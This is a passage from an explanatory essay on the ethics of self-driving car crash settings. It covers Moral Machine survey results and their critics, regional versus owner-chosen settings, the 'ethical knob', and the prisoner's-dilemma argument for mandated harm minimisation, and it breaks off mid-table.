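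The survey's website makes the gaps look larger by rescaling each preference so that the country with the weakest one scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces the scores of four countries. For saving more characters, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that none of the 117 ranked countries had a weaker preference, not that Japanese users were indifferent to numbers. If, for example, the weakest effect were 0.4 and the strongest 0.6, Japanese users would still have saved the larger group 70% of the time, compared with 77% for Americans.

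So if each country programmed its majority's answer, cars everywhere would usually do the same thing. The strength of a preference matters when it conflicts with another. Suppose that, in the three-path case without the barrier, both pedestrians are old and the bystander on the pavement is a child. One region counts a child's death as 1.5 times as bad as an old person's, and another counts it as 2.5 times as bad. Braking scores 1.0 in both regions. Mounting the pavement scores 0.75 in the first region (0.5 × 1.5) and 1.25 in the second (0.5 × 2.5). The car chooses the lower score, so it steers at the child in the first region and brakes in the second, although both regions value the child more.

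Some differences between countries correlate with known cultural and economic differences. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings of countries match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Countries with | Had a stronger preference for saving | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More individualistic cultures | More characters | 0.50 |
| More individualistic cultures | The young | 0.43 |
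| More economic inequality | People of higher status | 0.41 |
| Higher income per person | Law-abiding pedestrians | 0.34 |
| Stronger rule of law | Law-abiding pedestrians | 0.30 |
| Better health and survival for women relative to men | Women | 0.29 |

These correlations are moderate, and Awad and colleagues don't claim to know what causes them. To explain the link with inequality, they suggest that people who regularly encounter it may absorb it into their moral preferences. If so, cars that followed local values would give poor people less protection in the countries where they are already worst off.

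### Who answered, and what they could not say

The users were volunteers who came across a website. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not represent any country's population, and describe it as closer to the internet-connected people likely to adopt driverless cars early. They are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble those in other cultural surveys.

That's a reasonable defence of the broad clusters but a weaker one of the figures for individual countries. The smallest sample had 101 people. If each completed one session, they answered about 200 age dilemmas between them, and the margin of error would be about 0.12 in either direction, too wide to tell a country at 0.4 from one at 0.6.

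The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. Users knew exactly who each character was and who would die, information a car's planner never has. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair think unrealistic cases can still be informative when people respond differently to two similar ones, because the difference shows what they care about. But comparing cases in which the deaths are certain doesn't show how people would weigh a 10% risk to one person against a 30% risk to another.

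The most damaging criticism of the Moral Machine is that it forced people to choose which group to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some faced the same forced choice, and their answers matched the Moral Machine's global results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option chose equal treatment. Support for saving children over old people was 96.1% without that option and 22.2% with it.

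In a published reply (2020), Awad and colleagues object that the equal option was more attractive because, unlike the two unequal options, it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment on age dropped from 77.3% to 61.1%, so the wording mattered, but a majority still favored equal treatment.

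The reply also uses unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their session, 585,531 users adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, and they could put a slider in the middle to express equal treatment. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding, but the preference for high status disappeared, and the most common answer on status was equal treatment. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that the sliders understate support for equality, because each one started at a position based on the user's earlier answers and people don't like to contradict themselves.

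"Treat them equally" is also vague. It could mean tossing a coin, or ignoring personal features and following some other rule. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tested specific versions on 102 people in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. Each participant saw dilemmas about gender, status and age, with a third option, which was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time it was offered, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating.

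The table compares support for impartial treatment in this experiment with support in Bigman and Gray's second study.

| Dilemma | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Both studies clearly support ignoring gender and status. There is disagreement about age, because a majority in the newer study wanted to save the child once they saw what impartiality would involve. But the newer sample is small, and Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons. Neither study can show whether people in the Eastern or Southern cluster want equal treatment as much.

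### Later studies across cultures

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes an earlier study of ordinary trolley cases in 42 countries. People in every country ranked three versions of the problem, including the side track and the footbridge, in the same order of acceptability, but people in Eastern countries were less willing than those in Western ones to sacrifice anyone. A similar study of 45 countries had broadly consistent results.

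*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) is a more useful study for cars. It surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries about how cars should distribute risk in everyday traffic, and found very similar preferences. Most people in every country wanted the car to consider how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was. In each country, people generally did not want cyclists to get more protection than their greater vulnerability justified.

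Krügel and Uhl conclude that the world could agree more easily on how cars should handle risk than on how they should crash. Their study covered eight countries, far fewer than 130, so it may have missed some outliers. Still, the result considerably weakens the case for regional settings, because the countries seem to agree on the part of the setting that would affect the most people.

### The case for regional settings

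One democratic argument for regional settings is that the people who live with a rule should have a say in it, and that voters can hold their own legislature responsible in a way they can't hold a foreign carmaker. Jean-François Bonnefon, another of the Moral Machine's creators, makes a related complaint about the German Ethics Commission. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote him as having no objection to trusting specialists but regretting that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

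Another argument for regional settings is public acceptance. Awad and colleagues say that ethicists' work would be useless if the public rejected their solution and refused to use the cars. As with passenger sacrifice, a setting that people in one region find repugnant might delay adoption there and so lead to more deaths than it prevents.

This argument depends on people rejecting cars over such differences, and the Moral Machine provides no evidence that they would. Someone who saves the young character 80% of the time in a game may be willing to ride in a car that ignores age. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred that cars allowed on the road ignore personal features rather than use them. If people elsewhere share that preference, public acceptance favours a setting that could be the same everywhere.

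Supporters can also point out that traffic law already varies by country, including which side of the road people drive on and when pedestrians have priority, and few people consider this unjust. Safety rules for automated cars differ too. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules require the absence of unreasonable risk, while parts of a German regulation seem to assume no risk at all. But these precedents support only some kinds of variation, because driving on the left doesn't imply that anyone's life matters less.

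### Does a majority make a rule right?

Ava Thomas Wright, whose Kantian theory gives public law priority over private moral opinion, rejects programming cars with popular preferences. Some of the Moral Machine's creators had proposed a similar approach in a companion paper, with a machine settling dilemmas by aggregating people's opinions. Wright objects that majorities have held terrible moral views, including in Nazi Germany and the slave-owning American South. Wright also argues that even when a majority is right, its raw preferences have no authority, because democratic rule is legitimate only if it works through institutions that protect everyone's rights.

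The philosopher John Harris says, "Majorities are not necessarily right". He compares the Moral Machine to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair think Harris goes too far. They see no reason to treat moral preferences differently from other public preferences, which often change laws within the limits of constitutional rights. They also point out that researchers have yet to show that philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable than anyone else's. If moral truth depends on a group's beliefs, as relativists think, public preferences would matter even more.

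They make an exception for majorities that target a minority. Their example is a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly. This exception may cover more than they intend. In a region where most people drive everywhere, a vote to protect passengers over pedestrians would also favor the majority over a minority, since most voters would expect to be in the car.

Disagreement within regions is another problem. Even in a country where the effect of age was 0.6, one answer in five went against saving the young. Countries near opposite ends of the range differed by only about 10 percentage points. A regional setting would therefore leave a large minority in every region with a rule they reject, to accommodate a fairly small difference between majorities. Relativism doesn't help here, because it gives no reason why the relevant group should be a country instead of a city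 or a religious community.

Some preferences should be excluded whatever the local majority thinks. A car that protects an executive over a homeless person treats the homeless person as worth less, and Wright thinks settings based on status, sex, fitness or age fail to respect people's moral equality. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had included race. Its data might well have revealed a bias, but few people would take that as a reason to build racist cars. The designers included status but not race, which suggests they had already made a moral judgement about which preferences a car might follow.

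Surveys can still be useful. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach that combines the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement. A legislature could similarly use a survey to find out which rules it will have to explain. If it bans discrimination by age, for instance, the Moral Machine results are a good warning that many people will be angry when a car hits a child.

### Driving customs and the value of a life

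Cars may also need to behave differently from place to place because people's driving and walking habits vary. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain.

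One social scientist said cars should adapt to local customs about who yields. Cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States, for example, may be equally committed to avoiding harm but behave differently at pedestrian crossings. Another researcher thought a car would be safer if it accounted for how people apply traffic rules in practice, because it could then anticipate drivers who break them.

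An American safety consultant wanted self-driving cars to obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them. But the consultant also thought a car should sometimes match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that differs from the posted limit. These views are consistent if the aim is safety, because copying other drivers can reduce danger in one situation and increase it in another.

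A specialist in the ethics of automated vehicles said that cars must treat all road users equally, regardless of wealth or social identity. None of the examples of local customs that Suryana and colleagues give involves valuing some people's lives more than others'. The sample is small, and the remarks about adapting to local customs come from only two of the 18 experts. The researchers were collecting reasons, not counting how many experts held each view.

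Such adaptation can matter because pedestrians' reactions to the same manoeuvre can differ between regions. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) compared how Spanish and Australian participants judged the behaviour of a driverless car. The Spanish participants saw moderate braking as less aggressive than the Australians did, and emergency braking or a failure to yield as more aggressive. If pedestrians in one city treat gentle braking as an invitation to cross, a car there should brake gently only when it is going to let them cross.

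This doesn't require a regional ethics setting. A planner that minimises expected harm in both cities would brake differently in each, because the same manoeuvre produces different reactions. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's example of pulling out of a side road likewise applies one principle to different facts.

Some customs, however, shift risk from one group to another. Suppose drivers in a city usually pass cyclists with half a metre to spare. A car that copied them would save its passengers time but put cyclists in more danger. A regulator could ask whether the people who bear the risk are safer when the car follows the custom. Pedestrians are safer if a car yields as they expect, but the cyclists would be safer if it left more room, so the passing custom is in effect a local ranking of whose safety matters.

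### What each theory would allow to vary

Wright's Kantian view allows settings to differ between countries, because two legitimate public authorities may settle a disputed right differently. One country could give pedestrians priority on a stretch of road where another gives it to cars. They could also reach different answers in the disputed version of the three-path case, where the pedestrians have the right of way and the passenger hasn't accepted the barrier rule. But the setting has to come from law, not from a poll or a manufacturer's guess about local culture, and the law has to respect everyone's equality, which rules out ranking people by status in any country.

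A Kantian who agrees with Schmidt that the car may not kill an innocent passenger to save others would allow less regional variation, because a legislature could not make such a killing permissible by voting for it.

A rule-based deontologist would keep the duties fixed but might let local conditions determine whom they protect. Hübner and White's second definition of uninvolved people depends on who can reasonably expect to be safe, which varies from place to place. Someone walking in the road has little claim to be uninvolved on a motorway, but a much better one in a town without pavements, where everyone does it. Awad and colleagues make a similar point about the German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, so they might not accept a German view of who had created the danger. Regions could also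 choose different thresholds for acceptable risk.

A utilitarian would let the car's behaviour vary by region with anything that changes the consequences. An injury that is survivable near a good hospital may be fatal in a remote area, so the same crash should count as more harmful there. Local driving customs matter too, because they also affect the consequences. But the value of each person's wellbeing would not vary, because a local majority's low opinion of homeless people doesn't make their deaths less bad.

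The difficult case for a utilitarian is a region that refuses to accept driverless cars unless they favour people of high status. If the cars would prevent hundreds of deaths a year and the ranking would almost never affect a crash, an act utilitarian might accept the ranking. A rule utilitarian would worry about what other regions would demand if this one succeeded. The Moral Machine data contain no evidence that any region would insist on such a ranking, and when users could say directly how much status should matter, most chose equal treatment.

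## What is the case for letting the owner choose?

Any setting a region adopts leaves a large minority with a rule they reject. A personal setting would avoid this by letting each owner or passenger choose. Its defenders argue that people should decide for themselves whether to risk their own lives.

### The car as a moral proxy

In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar argues against the view that machines are morally neutral. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. While it is on, it attempts resuscitation even if the patient no longer wants it. Turning it off respects a decision not to be resuscitated. In both cases the device carries out someone's answer to a moral question, so Millar calls it a moral proxy, like a relative who speaks for an unconscious patient. An ideal proxy passes on what the patient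 wants without making any decisions.

Millar applies this to his own tunnel case, in which a car carrying a passenger, Steve, must hit either the child or the wall. If Google's engineers program the car to protect Steve, it acts as Google's proxy. But Steve may believe he ought to risk his life for a child, in which case Google has overruled him about his own death. Millar calls this paternalistic, and thinks it would be even if Google happened to choose what Steve would have chosen, because Steve had no say.

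A self-driving car can't take responsibility for the choice. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* groups it with other machines that act without continuous human input but lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. Some person or institution therefore has to take responsibility, and Millar thinks it should usually be the user.

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar compares the tunnel case to end-of-life decisions in hospitals. Cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients whether to be resuscitated. Millar expects drivers to differ in the same way. A very old driver might always choose to die for a child, while an animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer. He considers such choices reasonable because he thinks the tunnel case has no right answer.

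He wants the car to ask only about decisions that are serious enough, which is how doctors decide when to seek explicit consent. Asking drivers about every possible crash would make the cars impractical. For the serious decisions, he would use the medical standard of informed consent. The user must understand the choice, make it without pressure, have a reasonably full set of options and be free to change their mind. A factory default that nobody explains to Steve would fail this standard.

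### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, but Steve's choice of setting also determines whether the child lives, and nobody has asked the child. A reader of the Oxford blog Practical Ethics suggests a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

Millar says Steve is the right person to decide because his life is at risk and the manufacturer's isn't. That is a good reason to prefer Steve to the manufacturer, but the child's life is at risk too. If the car needed consent from everyone it might kill, Steve could veto hitting the wall and the child could veto staying on the road, which would leave the car no permitted path. The argument also doesn't count against letting a legislature decide, since it can consider both Steve and the child.

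The charge of paternalism also applies to only some of the choices a personal setting would allow, because paternalism means overriding people for their own good. A law that stopped Steve from sacrificing himself would be paternalistic, but a law that stopped his car from hitting the child would protect somebody else, as speed limits do. Millar's argument therefore supports letting owners accept more danger than the law requires, but gives much less support for letting them pass danger on to strangers.

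An owner's choice to accept danger can still affect other people. The animal lover who chooses the wall is the example closest to medicine, but only when alone in the car, because then no other person is at risk. If a friend is in the back seat, the owner is also accepting the danger on the friend's behalf.

The philosopher Roger Crisp raised a different problem in the Practical Ethics post. Millar thinks it would be absurd to let owners choose a car that swerves only to avoid males, so he must explain why personal convictions count within certain limits and not beyond them. Crisp finds it simpler to say that the tunnel case has a right answer but nobody knows what it is, so individuals should choose among the plausible ones. This still lets owners choose, but on a weaker basis, since uncertainty could equally be a reason for a legislature to pick a cautious rule.

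### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe what a personal setting might look like. The passenger turns a knob to one of three modes:

- In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers if this saves other people.
- In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths, using a default or a random choice to break ties.
- In egoistic mode, it always protects its passengers, even if several other people die.

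If no path endangers the passenger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. An owner could buy a car with one of these modes built in, but a knob would let them switch modes between trips, for example when a child is on board.

In the three-path case, the altruistic and impartial modes send the car into the barrier, while the egoistic mode sends it onto the pavement.

The three modes assume that the car knows who will die. To handle probabilities, Contissa and colleagues make the knob continuous. Its position, x, is the weight given to a passenger's life, and everyone else's life has a weight of 1 − x. The car takes the path with the lowest score:

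score = x × expected deaths of passengers + (1 − x) × expected deaths of others

In their example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a third party. The passenger sets the knob to x = 0.6, which gives their own life 1.5 times the weight of a stranger's. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the third party's chance of death were 0.7, the weighted risk of going straight would be only 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

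The number of people also affects the car's choice. With four passengers and two third parties at the original risks, the calculated harm is 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car now goes straight with the knob in the same position.

The table applies the knob to the three-path case.

| Knob position (x) | Value of passenger's life relative to a stranger's | A: brake in lane | B: barrier | C: pavement | Path chosen |
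|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 | Barrier |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Barrier |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.220 | 0.225 | Barrier |
| 0.56 | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.224 | 0.220 | Pavement |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Pavement |

The weighted risk of death is 0.4x for the barrier and 0.5(1 − x) for the pavement, so the car switches from the barrier to the pavement once x passes 5/9, or about 0.56. At that point the owner values their own life at 1.25 times a stranger's, which many people would consider a mild preference. But a small increase in x, from 0.50 to 0.56, cuts the passenger's risk of death from 0.4 to 0 and raises the bystander's from 0 to 0.5.

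The owner couldn't know in advance where this tipping point would be. If a path endangers only the passenger, with a chance of death p, and the best alternative has q expected deaths among other people, the car switches at x = q / (p + q). With a softer barrier that had only a 0.1 chance of killing the passenger, the switch would come at 0.83 instead of 0.56. An owner who set the knob to 0.6 would therefore choose the pavement on one bend and the barrier on another. That makes Millar's standard of informed consent hard to meet, because the owner doesn't really know what they are agreeing to.

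### How far should the knob turn?

Contissa and colleagues also consider very selfish settings. At x = 0.95, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. At x = 0.99, it would do so to spare the passenger a 2% risk, even though swerving would have a 98% chance of killing nobody. They doubt that the law should excuse such settings and suggest that selfish owners should pay higher insurance premiums. Patrick Lin has called adjustable settings "a terrible idea", partly because a manufacturer that offered a bad option would share the blame for its use.

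One compromise is to restrict the owner's choice. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* favours a legally required default with limited user control. It draws on research into choice architecture, the way the presentation of options affects what people choose. With a continuous knob, the limit could be a maximum value of x. At a maximum of 0.6, the car could avoid a risk to its passenger only if the expected deaths among other people were less than 1.5 times the passenger's risk of death. Even this limit would allow the car to mount the pavement in the three-path case.

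A separate ban on mounting the pavement would protect the bystander better. The car would then choose between the barrier, at 0.4x, and braking, at 1 − x. It would brake, and so endanger the two pedestrians, only if x exceeded 5/7 (about 0.71), which means the owner valued their own life at more than 2.5 times a stranger's.

An owner can't use the knob to set such a ban, because it only adjusts how much passengers count against everyone else. It doesn't distinguish a bystander from a pedestrian in the lane, or determine how the car should compare different third parties. Contissa and colleagues illustrate this comparison problem with a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, who adapts Rawls's theory of justice to have the car take the path on which the worst-off person fares best. Suppose that going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 0.6 chance of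 killing each of three passers-by. Leben's car would swerve, because the highest risk anyone faces would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues would have the car go straight, because somebody with an equal chance of being any of the four people would face a risk of 0.225 instead of 0.45.

The owner has no say in that disagreement, even though it is a moral one. This makes sense if owners have a right to choose because they are in danger, as Millar thinks. But then the knob mainly measures how much owners value their own lives, rather than their moral convictions.

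In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) let the car learn its own value of x. In their simulations, a genetic algorithm improves a population of neural networks by repeatedly varying the best performers, using records of collisions to seek a compromise between the passenger's preferences and social values. This could spare owners a difficult choice, but it gives up much of Millar's reason for having a knob, since the owner no longer decides.

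### A dial for how the car drives

Passengers might have a stronger claim to control everyday driving. In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), Johannes Himmelreich starts with left turns across oncoming traffic, which are among the most dangerous manoeuvres on roads where people drive on the right. A car could avoid them by driving round the block, but the trip would take longer. Merging on to a highway and taking a shortcut past a school involve similar trade-offs between safety and time.

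Himmelreich thinks neither a moral theory nor a survey can settle these trade-offs, because they are political questions about how people who disagree should live under shared rules. He compares them to eating meat. Someone may think eating meat is wrong and still oppose a ban, or believe that a private company has no authority to impose one. In his view, people can disagree for good reasons, and within reasonable limits they should be free to act on their own views, including by giving some priority to their own interests. He suggests that letting passengers set at least some of the car's driving parameters is one way to respect that freedom.

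Engineers have worked on controls of this kind. Trende and colleagues had 25 people drive in a simulator for 15 minutes and derived three driving styles from how they followed and overtook other vehicles. The adjustable settings in their project include the car's speed and the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

This proposal is narrower than the ethical knob because passengers would not have to rank anyone's life. But the dial can still move risk between people. A passenger who tells the car to turn left through small gaps saves time but puts oncoming drivers at more risk. Avoiding left turns makes those drivers slightly safer and adds a few minutes to the trip.

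A reader of Practical Ethics gives a harder example, in which manufacturers discover that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys 25% longer. Should owners be allowed to switch back to the full legal speed? The reader expects that most would, because human drivers already risk other people's safety to save time. The speed setting would affect every trip, so it could easily cause more deaths than a selfish crash setting that the car almost never uses.

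Letting the owner choose is easiest to defend if a public authority limits the risk to others and passengers choose freely within that limit. Someone in a hurry could skip a detour but couldn't make the car squeeze past cyclists.

### What does personal autonomy support?

Supporters of personal settings can also appeal to European policy. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission included personal autonomy among its eight ethical principles for driverless cars. The group called for cars to protect people's "capacity to decide about their movements" (quoted in Fossa 2022, *Autonomy and Automation*). Under this principle, designers should also accommodate different ideas of a good life.

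Fossa argues that these two aims conflict, because autonomy in the sense of making driving decisions favours cars that share control with a human, while autonomy in the sense of living as one likes favours full automation. Fully automated cars would let people with disabilities travel alone and free up the time people spend driving. A blind person would gain far more freedom from a fully automated car with a fixed crash setting than from an adjustable one that still needed a driver. Fossa also doubts that choosing preferences in advance would give users enough control to count as making their own driving decisions.

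The principle clearly supports letting people choose where they go and, usually, by which route. It is harder to apply to crashes, because a choice between the passenger and a pedestrian also affects the pedestrian. Fossa suggests that even automating the distance a car leaves to vulnerable road users might restrict the autonomy of the car's user. That may be true, but a cyclist has at least as much interest in that distance as the person in the car.

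Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, find a third kind of autonomy in the experts' report, the power to influence public decisions about transport. Crash settings distribute risk in public space, and other road users can't influence what an owner selects. To Santoni de Sio and Fossa, this suggests that a parliament or government agency should have the final authority. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair take a similar view in a 2025 book, which Hölzer quotes: "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill."

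Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, adds that programming a crash response can both increase and reduce moral freedom. It lets people deliberate about emergencies in which drivers could only react, but it may prevent an individual user from acting on their own convictions. He thinks the debate has focused too much on crashes and should look at functions cars already have, such as automated route planning. The owner's claim is stronger there because, for example, someone who avoids a certain road to protect their privacy usually puts nobody else in danger.

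### May an owner choose selfishly?

Nyholm (2018) asks in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* whether cars should always put their owners first. A personal setting would let each owner decide, but the moral theories still differ on which answers are acceptable.

For a utilitarian, x = 0.5 is the right setting because everyone counts equally. Turning the knob past 5/9 in the three-path case adds 0.1 expected deaths. Too much altruism is also a mistake, because at x = 0.2 the car would accept a 0.4 risk to its passenger to spare a stranger a 0.15 risk.

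A utilitarian might still allow selfish settings if people would otherwise refuse to use safer cars. Contissa and colleagues expect the knob to make driverless cars more acceptable to users. But this argument only justifies protecting passengers enough that they will use the cars. If x = 0.6 would satisfy most buyers, a government could require it in every car. Letting owners choose helps only if buyers want very different settings or care about having the choice.

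Kantians have a better reason to want a personal setting. On some Kantian views, the car may hit the barrier only if its passenger has accepted that risk, and a personal setting is a way to find out whether they have. Helping others at great personal sacrifice is a wide duty, so nobody could demand that an owner select the barrier. An owner who declines still may not select the pavement, because they have a duty not to kill the bystander. Wright would add that only public law can decide whose right gives way, so a legislature would have to define the options.

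A rule-based deontologist could reach a similar position from the everyday belief that people may refuse to give up their lives for strangers. Hübner and White's ban on involving bystanders would still rule out steering onto the pavement, so the owner could choose only between hitting the barrier and braking. Woollard's view makes even that choice doubtful, because if a car that brakes and hits two pedestrians does harm to them, a permission to refuse self-sacrifice may not justify the harm.

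Crisp advises an owner who is unsure which theory is right to choose the wall in the tunnel case, because that is the safest way to avoid doing wrong. Some people think that hitting the child is unjust killing, while others think the driver may refuse to die for a danger she didn't create. Hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong for her to swerve and save the child. Crisp makes an exception for people who step out deliberately to make a car swerve. If the car can't recognise them, he suggests, perhaps it should always carry on, so that nobody can exploit it.

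Crisp thinks the argument applies to designers as well as users. But a reader replied that people approve of the driver's sacrifice because she makes it voluntarily, and that few would approve of forcing it on her. The reply seems right, so Crisp has given a good reason for owners to choose the wall but not for governments to choose it for them.

### May parents favour their children?

Many owners would worry less about themselves than about a child in the back seat. Contissa and colleagues suggest that egoistic mode could also cover the passenger's family or other loved ones. Favoring loved ones seems more sympathetic than plain selfishness, since most people think a parent may save their own child from drowning before a stranger's.

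But in the drowning case, a parent who can reach only one child is choosing whom to rescue and didn't put the other in danger. In the three-path case, a parent who turns the knob past 5/9 sends the car at a bystander who was safe and may be somebody else's child. A deontologist can accept that parents have special duties to their children and still deny that those duties permit this. A Kantian like Schmidt would agree, because the bystander's right not to be killed doesn't depend on who is in the car.

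A utilitarian counts both children equally but has reason to value parental love, because children usually do better when somebody cares about them in particular. But that reason applies mostly to raising a child, and parents could love their children just as much if every car had an impartial setting.

Partiality gives a bystander's parents the same reason to protect their child as it gives the car's owner, but they have no control over the car. A parent who doesn't know whether their child will be in a car or on the pavement when a crash happens would have reason to want a rule that protects children in both places.

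An adult travelling alone may volunteer to hit a barrier to spare others, but a small child can't consent to that risk, and parents have a duty to protect their child. A car with an altruistic setting would therefore need to turn it off, or at least return to impartial mode, whenever a child was on board.

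## What happens if every owner chooses?

A parent who sets their car to protect the child in the back seat first shares the road with other parents who have chosen the same setting. Gogoll and Müller, philosophers who defend minimising total harm, think this is the main problem with personal settings.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argue that free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. For car owners, cooperating means having a car that minimises deaths, even when this sacrifices its own passenger.

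In an invented example, either one passenger or five other people die in every forced choice, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. If a person's chance of being the passenger in such a case is 1 unit of risk, her chance of being one of the five others is 5 units.

If all cars minimise deaths, an owner dies only when she is the passenger, so her risk is 1. If hers is the only selfish car, it saves her as its passenger, and other people's cars save her when she is one of the five, so her risk is 0. If all cars are selfish, she is safe as a passenger but dies whenever she is one of the five, so her risk is 5. If hers is the only car that minimises deaths, she dies in all six positions, so her risk is 6.

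| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Her car is selfish | 0 | 5 |

A selfish car lowers her risk by 1 in both columns. Everyone else has the same reason to choose one, and if they all do, each person's risk rises from 1 to 5.

Gogoll and Müller's own example is less extreme. As Pan (2022) summarises it, *Autonomous cars* describes three people travelling in two cars, with each person equally likely to be in either. One person dies if the cars minimise deaths, compared with an average of 1.5 if both are selfish. That average makes sense if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and either is equally likely to be the car that chooses. A selfish car carrying two people kills the one person in the other car, and a selfish car carrying one person kills two.

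In a passage that Bracanović quotes, Gogoll and Müller expect that even owners who would sacrifice themselves for a larger group will eventually switch to a selfish setting, once they realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller want the state to require one setting in every car, most easily through an industry standard that binds manufacturers. That setting would follow a single instruction, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

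In the example, this mandate removes the bottom row of the table. Nobody can reduce her risk to 0, but nobody faces a risk of 5 or 6 either.

### When the argument fails

The result depends heavily on the five-to-one ratio. If each case is a choice between one passenger and one other person, everyone's risk is 1 whether all cars sacrifice the passenger or all are selfish. An owner still gains by switching to the selfish setting, but a mandate would save no lives overall.

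In the three-path case, hitting the barrier would cause 0.4 expected deaths, while a selfish car would mount the pavement instead and cause 0.5. Universal selfishness would therefore cause a quarter more deaths in cases like this one, compared with five times as many in the five-to-one example. If a car carries more people than it endangers, a selfish setting and a death-minimising one will often choose the same path. Nobody knows how often driverless cars will have to choose between one passenger and a group, but such choices presumably make up a small share of an already rare kind of crash.

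The argument also assumes that people regularly swap roles. Someone who never rides in a car has a risk of 0 if all cars minimise deaths and a high risk if they are all selfish, so the mandate helps her. But she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because she has no setting to choose and nothing to offer owners in return for their restraint. Her complaint is that owners are shifting risk on to her.

At the other extreme, someone who always travels by car and is never among the people outside it has a risk of 1 under the mandate and 0 under free choice. The mandate isn't in her interest, though it may still be right. In practice she would probably be somewhere in between, since she might be one of the five others, riding in another car. The mandate lowers the risk for anyone who is more likely to be one of the others than the passenger. In five-to-one cases that is nearly everybody, but in one-to-one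 cases people who drive a lot would face a higher risk.

Finally, the table counts only the owner's risk. When she chooses a car that minimises deaths, she accepts 1 unit of risk and spares other people 5. If she values a stranger's life at more than a fifth of her own, she will choose that car even if no law requires it. With the ethical knob that Contissa and colleagues describe, the car would sacrifice five other people to save her only if she set the weight on her own life above 0.83.

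Other people's selfishness doesn't change this calculation, because her setting still leaves her worse off by 1 and others better off by 5. So if generous owners do switch, it will be because they resent being exploited. That could well happen, since people often stop cooperating when they think others are taking advantage of them, but the example can't show whether car owners would.

### Do people want selfish cars?

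Some evidence suggests that owners would choose settings that protect themselves. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The best-known evidence comes from six online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran with 1,928 Americans in 2015.

| Study | People | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76% said yes |
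| 2 | 451 | Whether a car should sacrifice its passenger for one pedestrian | 23% said yes |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, out of 100 | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that would sacrifice them and a relative |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points to give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car for themselves |
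| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average support below 50 out of 100 in every version |
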